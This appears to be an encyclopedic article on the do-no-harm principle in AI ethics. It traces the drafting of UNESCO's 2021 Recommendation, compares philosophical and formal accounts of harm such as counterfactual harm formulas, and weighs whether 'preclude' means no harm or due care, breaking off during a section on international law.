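# The do-no-harm principle for AI: risk assessment and the duty to preclude harm

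## What does the do-no-harm principle say, and where does its wording come from?

The do-no-harm principle holds that people should not make or use artificial intelligence (AI) in ways that cause harm. It came into AI from medicine, where it is called non-maleficence, and by the end of the 2010s most published lists of AI ethics principles included some version of it. Its most widely endorsed wording is in the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted on 23 November 2021. They agreed that where an AI system might do harm, there should be a risk assessment and "measures in order to preclude the occurrence of such harm".

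Doctors have long taught the maxim "first, do no harm". The philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress gave it its modern form in their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), which set out four principles for medicine: respect for the patient's autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. Non-maleficence is the duty not to inflict harm, which Beauchamp and Childress extend to not imposing risks of harm on others. A surgeon who operates with dirty instruments violates this duty. The textbook places the duty to prevent harm from other causes under beneficence, the duty to do good. A surgeon who walks past someone choking in a restaurant fails in beneficence. UNESCO's wording spans both duties, because a duty to adopt measures against harm calls for positive steps as well as restraint, and it can cover harm that a third party might do with the system.

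In their AI4People framework of 2018, Luciano Floridi and colleagues adopted all four principles from medical ethics and added a fifth, explicability. For *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 documents from companies, governments and other bodies, and found non-maleficence in 60 of them and beneficence in 41. The harms that concerned the guidelines were mostly discrimination, loss of privacy and bodily injury. Under most of the guidelines, developers should assess and reduce the risk of harm, though some damage might be unavoidable. But Jobin and her colleagues also noticed a disagreement between guidelines that called for avoiding harm at all costs and guidelines that called for weighing it against benefits.

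UNESCO's drafters were told of that disagreement from the beginning. *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), a working document that UNESCO prepared for them in April of that year, cites the survey by Jobin and her co-authors. The document lists the conflict between avoiding harm and "accepting some degree of harm" among those that existing guidelines had left open.

### Paragraphs 25 to 27

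The principle is in paragraph 25 of UNESCO's adopted text, under the heading "Proportionality and Do No Harm". The paragraph first states that AI technologies do not by themselves ensure that people or ecosystems flourish, so nobody may take a system's benefit for granted. It then requires proportionality, which means that a method must suit a legitimate aim and go no further than the aim needs. For example, a school that wants to know which pupils are absent has a legitimate aim, but face recognition in every corridor goes well beyond what it needs when a register would do. The requirement covers every process in the life cycle of an AI system, which UNESCO defines very broadly, from research and financing through use to disassembly.

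The last sentence of paragraph 25 sets out the duty to preclude harm. The duty applies whenever there is a "possible occurrence of any harm", with no minimum likelihood or severity. Read literally, this covers nearly every system in use, since even a spelling corrector can change the dose in a doctor's letter. The duty protects people, their rights and freedoms, communities, society at large, and the environment. Because it includes society at large, a harm need not have an identifiable victim. The paragraph does not define harm.

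Once the duty applies, it has two parts. First, somebody must carry out procedures for risk assessment, for which UNESCO later built its own tool, the Ethical Impact Assessment. Second, somebody must adopt measures to preclude the harm, so a developer who thoroughly documents a danger but changes nothing has met only the first part. The second part is stricter if "preclude" requires a harmless outcome than if it requires only due care, and the wording allows both readings.

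The sentence also uses the passive "should be ensured", without specifying who should ensure the assessment and measures. Under paragraph 9, all actors in the life cycle should respect the principles, and UNESCO's definition of an AI actor includes programmers, companies, universities and end-users. The weakness of such a broad definition is that each actor can shift responsibility to another. If a diagnostic system causes harm, the hospital that bought it can blame the manufacturer, which can in turn blame the way the hospital used it.

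Paragraph 26 concerns the choice of tool. Whoever makes that choice should be able to justify using AI at all, as well as the particular method, and the justification has three conditions:

- The method should be appropriate and proportional to a legitimate aim.
- It should not infringe UNESCO's foundational values, which are human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful and just societies. In particular, its use must not violate or abuse human rights.
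- It should fit the context and rest on "rigorous scientific foundations".

Software meant to judge a job applicant's honesty from facial movements could serve a legitimate aim and still fail the last condition, because the science behind it is poor.

A justified method is not enough where a decision's effect is irreversible or hard to reverse, or where life and death may be at stake. In these cases "final human determination should apply", meaning that a person must have the last word. UNESCO also says that AI systems should not be used at all for social scoring or mass surveillance. Social scoring means rating people on their conduct across many parts of life, so that the rating affects how institutions treat them. Everything else in these paragraphs depends on the case, but even a favourable risk assessment cannot justify these two uses. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch, in *UNESCO adopts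 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), welcomed the language on mass surveillance and said such language was sorely missing from the European Commission's draft AI Act of the time.

Paragraph 27, headed "Safety and security", overlaps with the duty to preclude harm. Under it, "unwanted harms (safety risks)" and vulnerabilities to attack should be avoided, addressed, prevented and eliminated throughout the life cycle. "Eliminated" is as strong a word as "preclude". The phrase in brackets is loosely drafted because it treats harm and risk as the same thing. Safety engineers distinguish between them, and much of the argument over what the duty requires depends on that distinction.

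### Hazard, risk and residual risk

A pan of boiling water on a kitchen stove, with a small child in the house, illustrates the difference between harm, hazard and risk. The potential harm is a scald, which would leave the child's health worse than it is now. The pan is the hazard, a condition that can lead to harm but may never do so. With an AI system, the hazard may also be the system's behavior. The risk is the likelihood of the scald combined with its severity, so it is higher if the handle sticks out over the edge of the stove, and higher still if the pan is large.

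A preventive measure is any step that removes the hazard, makes the harm less likely or makes it less severe. A parent who serves a cold supper removes the hazard. Turning the pan's handle inwards, or putting a gate across the kitchen door, makes a scald less likely. Heating less water makes it less severe. The risk that remains after these measures is the residual risk. For example, the child may learn to open the gate.

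UNESCO's principle applies whenever any harm is possible, so it applies as soon as a parent puts a pan on the stove. It is less clear what the parent must then do. If "preclude" means that no scald may happen, the parent has to serve a cold supper, the only entirely safe option. If it means taking proper care, using a gate and turning the pan's handle may be enough, even though some risk remains.

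### How the wording changed

The first version of the Recommendation did not contain the do-no-harm sentence. UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, commissioned the Recommendation in November 2019, and in March 2020 the Director-General appointed 24 independent experts to draft it. UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), dated 15 May, included a principle headed "Proportionality". This principle barred only an "excessive negative infringement" of the foundational values, so it could have allowed a moderate one. A separate principle on safety dealt with "unintended harms".

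The experts revised this text over the summer, after a public consultation that drew more than 50,000 comments. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated 7 September, has the new heading and a nearly final version of the sentence on risk assessment and preclusion. The experts also deleted "excessive", which had left room for moderate infringements. However, paragraph 11 of the adopted text still allows limits on human rights that are lawful, reasonable, necessary and proportionate.

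| | May 2020 | September 2020 | Adopted November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | Proportionality | Proportionality and do no harm | Proportionality and Do No Harm |
| Duty to assess risk and preclude harm | Absent | Present | Present |
| What the duty protects | – | Human beings, environment, ecosystems | Also human rights and freedoms, communities, society at large |
| Infringement of foundational values | Ruled out if "excessive" | Ruled out | Ruled out, with special mention of human rights |
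| Choice that needs a justification | The AI method | The AI method | Using AI at all, and the method |
| Final human determination | Not in this principle | Life and death decisions | Also irreversible or hard-to-reverse effects |
| Uses ruled out | None | None | Social scoring, mass surveillance |

The experts evidently drew on comments from UN agencies when they wrote the September draft. The heads of the agencies meet in a Chief Executives Board, whose programme committee discussed the May text and sent the experts a joint response, the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group on the Ethics* (2020). The agencies wrote that proportionality "could be more clearly unpacked", called impact assessments critically important, and asked for guidance on cases where avoiding harm conflicts with accepting some of it. The experts' new paragraph on safety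 repeats a phrase from the agencies' passage on data, "sustainable, privacy-protective data access frameworks", word for word.

Yet the agencies did not ask for a do-no-harm principle in that response. No member asked for one at the committee's meeting on 29 July either, according to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes on its virtual consultation* (2020). Members there pressed for assessments before deployment, to prevent misuse, and for explicit attention to due diligence by companies. The response is weaker evidence of outside pressure because UNESCO itself led the group that drafted it. Demand for the first half of the duty, the assessment, is therefore documented. It is not known who proposed the words "do no harm" and "preclude", which could have come from any of the 50,000 comments or from the experts themselves.

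The next changes came after governments had read the text. Forty-eight member states and two observers sent written comments by the end of 2020, and UNESCO's secretariat worked these into a new draft in January and February 2021. Government experts from 102 states then negotiated that draft online in April and June. Their rapporteur, Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia, wrote in UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) that the delegates left paragraph 25 in square brackets in April, the usual mark for wording still in dispute. In June they withdrew their amendments and approved the paragraph "as original". Geingos did not record what the amendments were, which states had proposed them or why the delegates withdrew them.

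Her phrase "as original" still helps to date the longer list of what the duty protects. The June text, UNESCO (2021), already includes human rights, communities and society at large. If the delegates changed nothing in paragraph 25, these additions must have been in the draft they started from, and most likely came from the secretariat's revision at the beginning of the year. Paragraph 14, which states that no one should be harmed during the life cycle of an AI system, supports this dating. Its September draft mentioned only individual human beings, but UNESCO's rapporteur noted that by April delegates were already arguing over how it treated harm to "human communities".

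Less evidence survives for paragraph 26. Between the two sessions, a working group met for more than 40 hours to go through paragraphs 26 to 134, with over 300 amendments to consider. Geingos reported quarrels over privacy, whistle-blowers and minority languages, and named the states that wanted their objections noted. She reported nothing about social scoring or mass surveillance. The bans on these two practices may have come from the secretariat's revision or from the working group.

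The requirement to justify using AI at all is easier to trace. The April 2020 UNESCO working document proposed asking first whether AI is appropriate in a given area of the public sector, and only then which method to use. It added that in some situations the better choice could be "not to use the technology at all". The experts left the question of whether AI is appropriate out of both 2020 drafts, and it returned in 2021.

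### A duty that binds no one

The Recommendation has no legal force of its own. Under UNESCO's rules, the General Conference uses recommendations to set out norms and invite states to apply them. States do not ratify a recommendation, but UNESCO asks them to report on what they have done, generally every four years. UNESCO addresses this one first to member states, both as makers and users of AI and as the authorities who write laws for everyone else. It also gives "ethical guidance" to companies and other AI actors.

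To make the point explicit, Russia proposed the words "on a voluntary basis", which are now in the preamble. UNESCO's rapporteur recorded that several delegations thought this was obvious but accepted the addition. Right afterwards, in a dispute over the role of businesses, delegates agreed not to weaken the text too much, partly because the voluntary basis was now in writing. That basis may also explain how expressions as sweeping as "any harm" and "preclude" survived a negotiation among 102 states, since governments can more easily accept strong wording when nobody can hold them to it. Global Partners Digital, in *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), still expected the text to carry "significant normative value" as a negotiated standard that later rules could refer to.

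The UN's own organisations were among the first to build on the Recommendation. In September 2022 their heads endorsed the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in the United Nations*, ten principles for the AI that the UN system develops, buys and uses. UNESCO and the UN Secretariat's technology office led the drafting and adapted the principles from the Recommendation. They split its joint heading, making "do no harm" the first principle and "defined purpose, necessity and proportionality" the second. "Safety and security" is the third. Under the first principle, UN bodies should not use AI in ways that cause or worsen harm, and they should monitor its intended and unintended effects.

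Separating do-no-harm from proportionality matters because the two can conflict. Proportionality involves weighing a system's harms against its aim, so a harmful system may look proportionate if the aim is important enough. When do-no-harm is a separate principle, an agency cannot answer a complaint about harm merely by showing that the system was a suitable means to a good end and went no further than necessary. UNESCO's paragraph 25 arguably has the same effect, since its sentences apply together, but a reader of the joint heading could easily take harm to be just one more factor to weigh.

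It is unknown whether the drafters had this in mind. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes on its virtual consultation* (2022), the minutes of the meeting that approved the principles, gives no reason for the change. It does record a practical difficulty. Outside developers make most of the AI systems that UN bodies use, so an agency's preventive measures will often consist of what it demands or refuses as a buyer. Committee members called do-no-harm "critical from the perspective of peace and security". They also spoke of understanding "acceptable levels of risk", which concedes that some risk will remain, but they did not propose a level.

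## What counts as harm?

A duty to preclude harm is undefined without a baseline, the situation to which the victim's is compared. UNESCO's paragraph 25 does not specify one. Suppose that a hospital's triage software puts a man with chest pain at the back of the queue, and he has a heart attack in the waiting room. He is worse off than if a doctor had seen him at once, but perhaps no worse off than if the software had never existed, because the nurse it replaced might have made the same mistake. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026), which deals with learning public health policies from data, argues more generally that because "harm is inherently relative", anyone who wants to limit it must specify a reference policy.

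### Three baselines

The leading account in philosophy is the counterfactual comparative account, which says that an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends a version in which an event is harmful for someone if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur. Carlson (2018) gives a standard wording that covers actions as well as events.

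Under the temporal account, a person is harmed if they are worse off than before. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a variant in which an event harms people by causing them to be worse off than they were. Rights-based accounts compare the person's situation with the one they had a right to. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg developed the best-known version in *Harm to Others* (1984), which defines harm, for the purposes of criminal law, as a setback to someone's interests that also violates their rights.

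These accounts come apart when someone fails to get a benefit. Suppose that Clara applies for a housing allowance and qualifies under the rules, but the council's software misreads her payslip and rejects her. Before the council bought the software, a caseworker decided such applications, and he rejected nearly everyone from Clara's neighborhood. He would have rejected her too. Clara is therefore no worse off than she would otherwise have been, and under the counterfactual account the software did not harm her. She never had the allowance, so the temporal account gives the same answer. But she had a right to the money and did not get it, which makes it a harm under the rights-based account. Other cases divide the accounts differently:

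| Case | Worse off than otherwise? | Worse off than before? | Worse off than entitled to be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software wrongly rejects Clara; the caseworker would have rejected her too | No | No | Yes |
| Software wrongly rejects Clara; the caseworker would have approved her | Yes | No | Yes |
| Software correctly stops an allowance that the council was paying by mistake | Yes | Yes | No |
| Software selects a drug that slows an incurable disease but cannot stop it | No | Yes | No |

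The temporal account is the least suitable for a duty to preclude harm. It implies that a doctor who slows a fatal disease does harm, while a council that wrongly turns away first-time applicants does none. The counterfactual account handles both cases well, but a supplier could use it to defend software that is just as unfair as the caseworker it replaced. A rights-based account rules out that defense, but it works only where people's rights are settled. It also overlooks that a family that loses a mistaken payment overnight may be in serious trouble even though it had no right to the money.

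Clara's case is an example of preemption, in which one cause produces a bad outcome that another would otherwise have produced. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a case from the philosopher Ben Bradley, in which Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so under the counterfactual account the heart attack did not harm him, which is hard to believe.

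The counterfactual account can also imply harm where there seems to be none. Suppose Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on this account Batman has harmed him merely by not being generous. By the same reasoning, a company that decides not to build a medical AI system harms every patient the system would have cured.

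If physical processes involve chance, there may be no single fact about what would have happened without a given event. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that on the standard approach to counterfactuals, the value of any event for a person would then range from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. They think the only way to avoid this result is to adopt a theory of counterfactuals that lets us ignore freakish scenarios.

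### A formula for counterfactual harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the counterfactual account into a formula that an algorithm can use. They model a decision as an action *a*, taken in circumstances *x*, that leads to an outcome *y*. A utility function *U* gives a number for how good the result is for the person affected. The analyst also chooses a default action *ā*, such as giving no treatment, as the baseline. The harm is then:

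> harm(a, x, y) = Σ P(y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

Here y′ is an outcome that the default action might have had, and P(y′ | a, x, y) is the probability of that outcome given what actually happened. For each y′, the formula subtracts the person's actual utility from the utility they would have had. The "max" replaces negative results with zero, so scenarios in which the person would have done worse cannot offset those in which they would have done better. The sum is over every y′. Benefit has the same formula with the subtraction reversed, and an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its expected utility minus that of the default.

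An agent that maximizes expected utility will accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. To make the agent averse to harm, Richens and his co-authors replace the utility U with a harm-penalized utility, V = U − λh, where h is the harm and λ (lambda) is the degree of harm aversion. If λ is 2, the agent needs three extra units of benefit to accept an extra unit of harm.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A safe treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 in every 100 recover. A risky treatment cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Both treatments have the same recovery rate, so a doctor who looks only at that rate has no reason to prefer either one.

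The harm depends on what would have happened to each patient without treatment. Richens and his colleagues assume that the allergy is unrelated to a patient's ability to survive the disease, so half of the 20 allergic patients in every 100 would have recovered untreated. The risky treatment therefore kills 10 people who would have lived.

| Patients in every 100 | Safe treatment | Risky treatment |
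|---|---|---|
| Recover with or without treatment | 50 | 40 |
| Recover only if treated | 30 | 40 |
| Die with or without treatment | 20 | 10 |
| Die only if treated | 0 | 10 |

If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the expected harm is 0 for the safe treatment and 0.1 for the risky one. Their expected harm-penalized utilities are 0.8 and 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the safe treatment scores higher with any aversion to harm (λ > 0).

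These figures change if the safe treatment is already standard and the analyst makes it the default. The expected harm of the risky treatment rises to 0.16, because 80% of the allergic patients would have survived on the safe one. Leaving patients untreated, which had no harm when it was the default, now has an expected harm of 0.3.

Richens and colleagues also applied the formula to trial results for aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, with a dose of zero as the default. They found that a dose below the most effective one could cut the expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the drug's effect. They also proved, under mild assumptions, that if an agent's objective depends only on outcomes, its best policy is needlessly harmful in at least one environment. This implies that systems that check their own actions for harm need a model of what would otherwise have happened.

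### Harm as the cause of a bad outcome

Beckers and colleagues also use a default, but theirs is a level of well-being instead of an action. An action harms someone if it leaves them below the default level and, compared with some alternative action, caused this outcome instead of a better one. Their definition of causation comes from Halpern's earlier work, which allows one to hold some of the actual facts fixed while imagining the alternative. In Batman's case, one holds fixed that the cannonball did not kill him. He would then have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him. If the default for Clara is to have the allowance, one can likewise hold fixed that the caseworker did not reject her, and conclude that the software did harm her.

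The default level also explains why Batman does not harm Robin by not giving him the golf clubs. Robin has no reason to expect a gift, so having no clubs does not put him below the default. If he were Batman's caddy and had received a new set every season, the default would be different and Batman would harm him. Similarly, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. Because the default depends largely on what a person is entitled to expect, this definition comes close to a rights-based account.

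Beckers and his co-authors also discuss an autonomous car that finds a stationary car in its path. Bob, the driver, would need 10 seconds to take over, but the collision is 8 seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob less badly than the collision would have. If the default is that Bob is unhurt, the car has harmed him. "Strict harm" also requires that the alternative would not have been even worse. The manufacturer can say that the car did no strict harm, because its only other option was to do nothing and crash. Bob answers that it could have alerted him, and that he would have swerved around the obstacle. If the model includes this option and Bob is right about his driving, the car did strict harm. The definition cannot settle the dispute, but it shows that the verdict depends on which options the manufacturer gave the car.

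Each team has found cases that are awkward for the other's definition. Beckers and his co-authors imagine a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, Richens's formula gives a harm of zero. Richens and his co-authors reply that nobody has to choose that default, and that the natural default here is to give no treatment. Their own example is a soldier drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sniper will shoot if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot the soldier if the officer does not, so the soldier dies whatever the officer does. Yet Beckers's causal definition allows us to hold fixed the fact that the sniper waiting for a rescue never fired, and so the officer's decision to stay on the bank counts as a harm.

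Richens's formula is probably more useful for assessing risk in advance, because it gives an expected amount of harm and can handle continuous quantities such as doses. The causal definition is better suited to judging, after an accident, whether someone has a complaint. Both still require someone to choose and defend a default.

### The due-care objection

Counterfactual harm may not be what doctors mean by "do no harm". Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, point out that Beauchamp and Childress judge a risky act by whether it departs from a standard of due care. Doctors often accept several treatments for one condition because patients do equally well on each in trials. A doctor who prescribes any of these has taken due care, even if some patients die who would have lived on another treatment. The doctor has harmed those patients under the counterfactual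 definition, but not if doing no harm means taking due care.

Sarvet and Stensrud propose an alternative called interventionist harm. A treatment is harmful in this sense if patients with the same known, relevant features can expect to do worse with it than without it. The risky treatment in Richens's example is not harmful by this definition, since 80% of patients recover with it and 50% without it. But it also comes out equal to the safe treatment, which is the result Richens and his co-authors wanted to avoid.

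The more serious objection is that more people will generally die if policymakers penalize counterfactual harm. Suppose that, in Richens's example, only the risky treatment is available and the doctor's harm aversion is 4. Treating a patient is then worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and not treating is worth 0.5. The doctor therefore withholds the treatment, and 50 of every 100 patients die instead of 20.

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil made a similar complaint using Russian roulette, where an aversion to harm can lead a player to prefer a one-in-six chance of death to a one-in-seven chance. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply by applying the same numbers to a bail hearing. Five in six people avoid rearrest before trial if the judge releases them without bail, and six in seven do if the judge demands cash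 bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for about 14% of people and causes one for about 12%. A judge who gives double weight to the rearrests that bail causes will choose release, and that weighting is a defensible view of how cautious the state should be about coercion.

This reply shows that harm aversion need not be absurd, but it does not justify the doctor's decision to let 30 more patients die. Most patients would surely want the treatment that gives them the best chance of survival. The case for harm aversion is stronger when one person or institution forces a risk on another, as courts do and as companies sometimes do with AI.

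*Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) describes a further difficulty that arises with more than two options. In its hypothetical tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones. But weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment. A doctor who tries to minimize harm at each step, switching from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, therefore ends up with an option more harmful than no treatment.

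The problem arises because the baseline changes at each step, from no treatment to strong antibiotics. If the doctor measures every option against the same default, each option has a single figure for expected harm, so the ranking cannot be circular. Koch and colleagues proved more generally that harm-averse preferences are consistent if one ranks complete sets of potential outcomes, including those that did not happen.

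### Why data seldom reveal individual harm

Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. A trial of the risky treatment would show that 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients recover, but not which of the treated patients who died would have lived without treatment. In every 100 treated patients, that could be anywhere from none to all 20 who died. A trial of the safe treatment would produce the same recovery rates and so the same range. Telling the two treatments apart requires knowing how they work, in particular that the safe one never makes anyone worse.

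Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) note in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* that a trial alone gives an exact figure for counterfactual harm only if death is certain or impossible in one of the groups. The computer scientists Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl argue that other data can help. In their hypothetical example, a treatment lowers the death rate among men by 28 percentage points in a trial, so it appears safe. They then add records of men who chose for themselves whether to take it, and calculate that 21% of all men would die with the treatment but live without it.

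Sarvet and Stensrud answer that detecting this harm doesn't require counterfactuals. The same data show that the treatment lowers the death rate by 70 percentage points among men who would choose it and raises it by 70 points among men who would not. The second group makes up 30% of the men, so the additional deaths in it amount to 21% of all the men. Sarvet and Stensrud also proved that when trial data and other records can be properly combined, the two methods always agree on whether the data establish any harm. For someone assessing an AI system, the useful step in either method is to look for a measurable group of people who do worse with the system.

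When nobody knows how a treatment works, Richens and his co-authors suggest assuming the highest harm that the data allow. This is cautious, but in their example both treatments would be assigned a harm of 0.2, so the formula would no longer favor the safe one.

Some uses of AI have a baseline that is easier to observe. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) deals with software that narrows the options for a human expert, such as the possible diagnoses for a scan. The baseline is the expert alone, so the software can do harm only where the expert alone would have been right. Under certain assumptions, developers can estimate the average harm from existing data, or at least bound it.

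### Is a risk already a harm?

A self-driving car with faulty brakes approaches a pedestrian at a crossing, and the brakes happen to work. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that people have an interest in facing less risk, so exposure to risk harms them even if no injury follows. John Oberdiek argued in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that imposing a risk damages people's autonomy by taking away safe options. The pedestrian thought the crossing was a safe way over the road, but the faulty brakes made it unsafe.

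Critics such as Stephen Perry, in *Risk, Harm, and Responsibility* (1995), doubt that risk is a harm in its own right. A risk often reflects what the observer doesn't know. If a car with unreliable brakes stops in time for a pedestrian, an engineer who knew the exact state of the brakes could have predicted that they would work, and a pedestrian who never noticed the danger seems to have lost nothing.

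The critics' view that imposing a risk is not itself a harm suits UNESCO's duty better. If it were a harm, precluding harm would mean precluding all risk, and hardly any system could be used. The duty also does not need such a broad notion of harm, because it already applies when harm is merely possible. Beauchamp and Childress likewise treat imposing a risk as a breach of non-maleficence without having to count the risk as a harm.

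### Harm to groups, societies and ecosystems

A large fleet of cars can be nearly certain to injure somebody even when the risk to each pedestrian is tiny. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* says it is often unrealistic to require that a policy for a whole population harm no one, and proposes keeping the harm to an acceptable level.

Adding up harm is also difficult. One policy might be certain to harm one person, while another gives each of *n* people a 1/*n* chance of the same harm. The expected total is the same, but in *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern argue that summing individual harms, weighted by their probability, is not always appropriate. People's perceptions also differ from this sum. *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes* (2021) starts from the observation that people tend to overweight small probabilities.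 If they react to a risk of 1 in 1,000 as though it were 3 in 1,000, one expected death spread over 1,000 people will seem as bad as three. Concentrating the risk on one person would then seem less harmful, although it is less fair.

Harm to a group, which UNESCO's duty also covers, can be easier to prove than harm to any one member. Suppose recruitment software rejects qualified women slightly more often than equally qualified men. A rejected woman usually cannot show that she would have got an interview, because nobody can observe what would otherwise have happened to her. But the rejection rates can show that women as a group lost interviews. An assessor who looks only for identifiable victims will miss this harm.

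Other harms are too small for any one person to notice. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases every victim's pain imperceptibly. Together, the presses cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. AI-written news could damage public debate in this way. One fabricated article misleads few readers, but a large number of them makes all news harder to trust. An assessor who compares the world with and without a single text generator will find almost no harm, since the others would still be running. It makes more sense to assess the combined effect of all the generators, and then ask what each developer should do about its share.

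An ecosystem has no preferences that a utility function could represent, so an assessor has to use physical measures, such as the water level of a river or the number of species in it. The assessor still has to choose a baseline. For example, a data center might draw cooling water from a river that is already shrinking in a drought. If the baseline is last year's level, the whole drop counts as harm. If it is the level the river would have without the data center, only the drop caused by the data center counts. If it is a legal minimum flow, there is no harm until the river falls below it.

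## Does "preclude" require that no harm occurs, or that due care is taken?

Choosing a baseline lets an assessor determine whether an AI system harmed someone, but not whether anybody failed in a duty. Suppose a hospital tests its triage software thoroughly, trains its nurses to overrule it and has a doctor check the queue every hour. The software still puts a man with chest pain at the back, and he has a heart attack before the doctor's next check. The hospital has breached UNESCO's duty to "preclude" harm if that duty requires that no harm occur, but probably not if it requires due care.

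Lawyers distinguish between obligations of result and obligations of conduct. A courier who guarantees delivery by noon has an obligation of result, and breaches it by arriving at one o'clock, however bad the traffic was. A surgeon normally has an obligation of conduct, and meets it by operating with proper skill and care, even if the patient does not recover. When states have an obligation of conduct, the care they must take is usually called due diligence.

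### Three readings of the text

UNESCO's sentence could be an absolute ban, under which every harm is a breach. It could also be a duty of due care, under which a harm is a breach only if somebody did too little to prevent it. A mixed reading combines flat bans on a few uses of AI with due care for all the others. Other passages of the Recommendation help to choose between these readings:

| Wording (paragraph) | Absolute ban | Due care | Mixed reading |
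|---|---|---|---|
| "any harm" and "preclude" (25) | Fits | Fits as an aim | Fits as an aim |
| "procedures" and "measures in order to" (25) | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| Nobody "should be harmed" (14) | Fits | Fits as an aim | Fits as an aim |
| Actors should "reduce" environmental impact (18) | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| "all reasonable efforts" against discrimination (29) | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
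| No social scoring or mass surveillance (26) | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |

Supporters of an absolute ban can cite the verb "preclude", which means to make something impossible. UNESCO could have used a weaker verb, as it did in paragraph 12, which refers only to adequate measures to "mitigate risks".

Under paragraph 25, however, people should ensure that there are procedures for assessing risk and that somebody adopts measures "in order to preclude" harm. The words "in order to" make a harmless outcome the purpose of the measures. A landlord who must fit smoke alarms in order to prevent deaths has met that duty once working alarms are in place, even if a tenant later dies in a fire. The purpose still matters, because fitting alarms without batteries would not meet the duty. Similarly, a developer has to choose measures that could plausibly stop the harm, and cannot aim from the start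 for some tolerable level of it.

The word "should" is weaker evidence for the due-care reading than it seems. It shows that the Recommendation is not binding, but a non-binding duty can still be a duty to achieve a result, as when a host tells guests that they should arrive by eight. Earlier in the same paragraph, UNESCO used "shall" for proportionality, saying that no process "shall exceed what is necessary" for a legitimate aim, so that requirement is worded more firmly than the duty to preclude harm. But the verbs are too inconsistent to support much of a conclusion, since even the bans on social scoring and mass surveillance use only "should not".

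The proportionality rules are stronger evidence, because they assume that people may use some systems that might do harm. If nobody could, there would be little left to weigh against a legitimate aim. UNESCO would have no need to ask for a final human decision where life and death may be at stake, because nobody could use AI there at all. An absolute ban on environmental harm would also rule out AI, since every AI system runs on electricity, yet paragraph 18 asks those involved to reduce AI's carbon footprint.

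Due care alone cannot explain the whole text either. A government that carefully assessed a mass surveillance system and fitted it with excellent safeguards would still go against paragraph 26. The same paragraph states without qualification that the use of a method "must not violate or abuse human rights". A lawful and proportionate limit on a right does not count as a violation, but if a violation does occur, the care that went into the system is no defense.

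The mixed reading therefore fits best. Its weakness is that UNESCO does not define the banned uses, so much depends on how a government labels its system. Forty cameras searching a railway station for one missing child are probably not mass surveillance, but they could easily become mass surveillance if the police left them running and kept the recordings.

Paragraph 27, on safety, is the hardest passage to reconcile with due care, because it calls for unwanted harms to be "prevented and eliminated". The UN system's 2022 principles for its own use of AI, which UNESCO helped to draft, are much milder and do not promise a harmless outcome. Their aim in dealing with safety risks is to "prevent where possible, and/or limit" harm. This may be evidence that UNESCO never meant "eliminated" literally, or the drafters may have softened the wording because it was too strict for organizations that would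 have to follow it.

### How international law answered the same question

Governments faced this ambiguity long before AI, because pollution from one country can harm another. International law's no-harm rule against such damage goes back to a dispute over a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes drifted into Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no state may permit serious injury of this kind from its territory. It also required the smelter to "refrain from causing any damage through fumes", which is close to an obligation of result. But that order concerned a single polluter whose effects scientists had already studied in detail.

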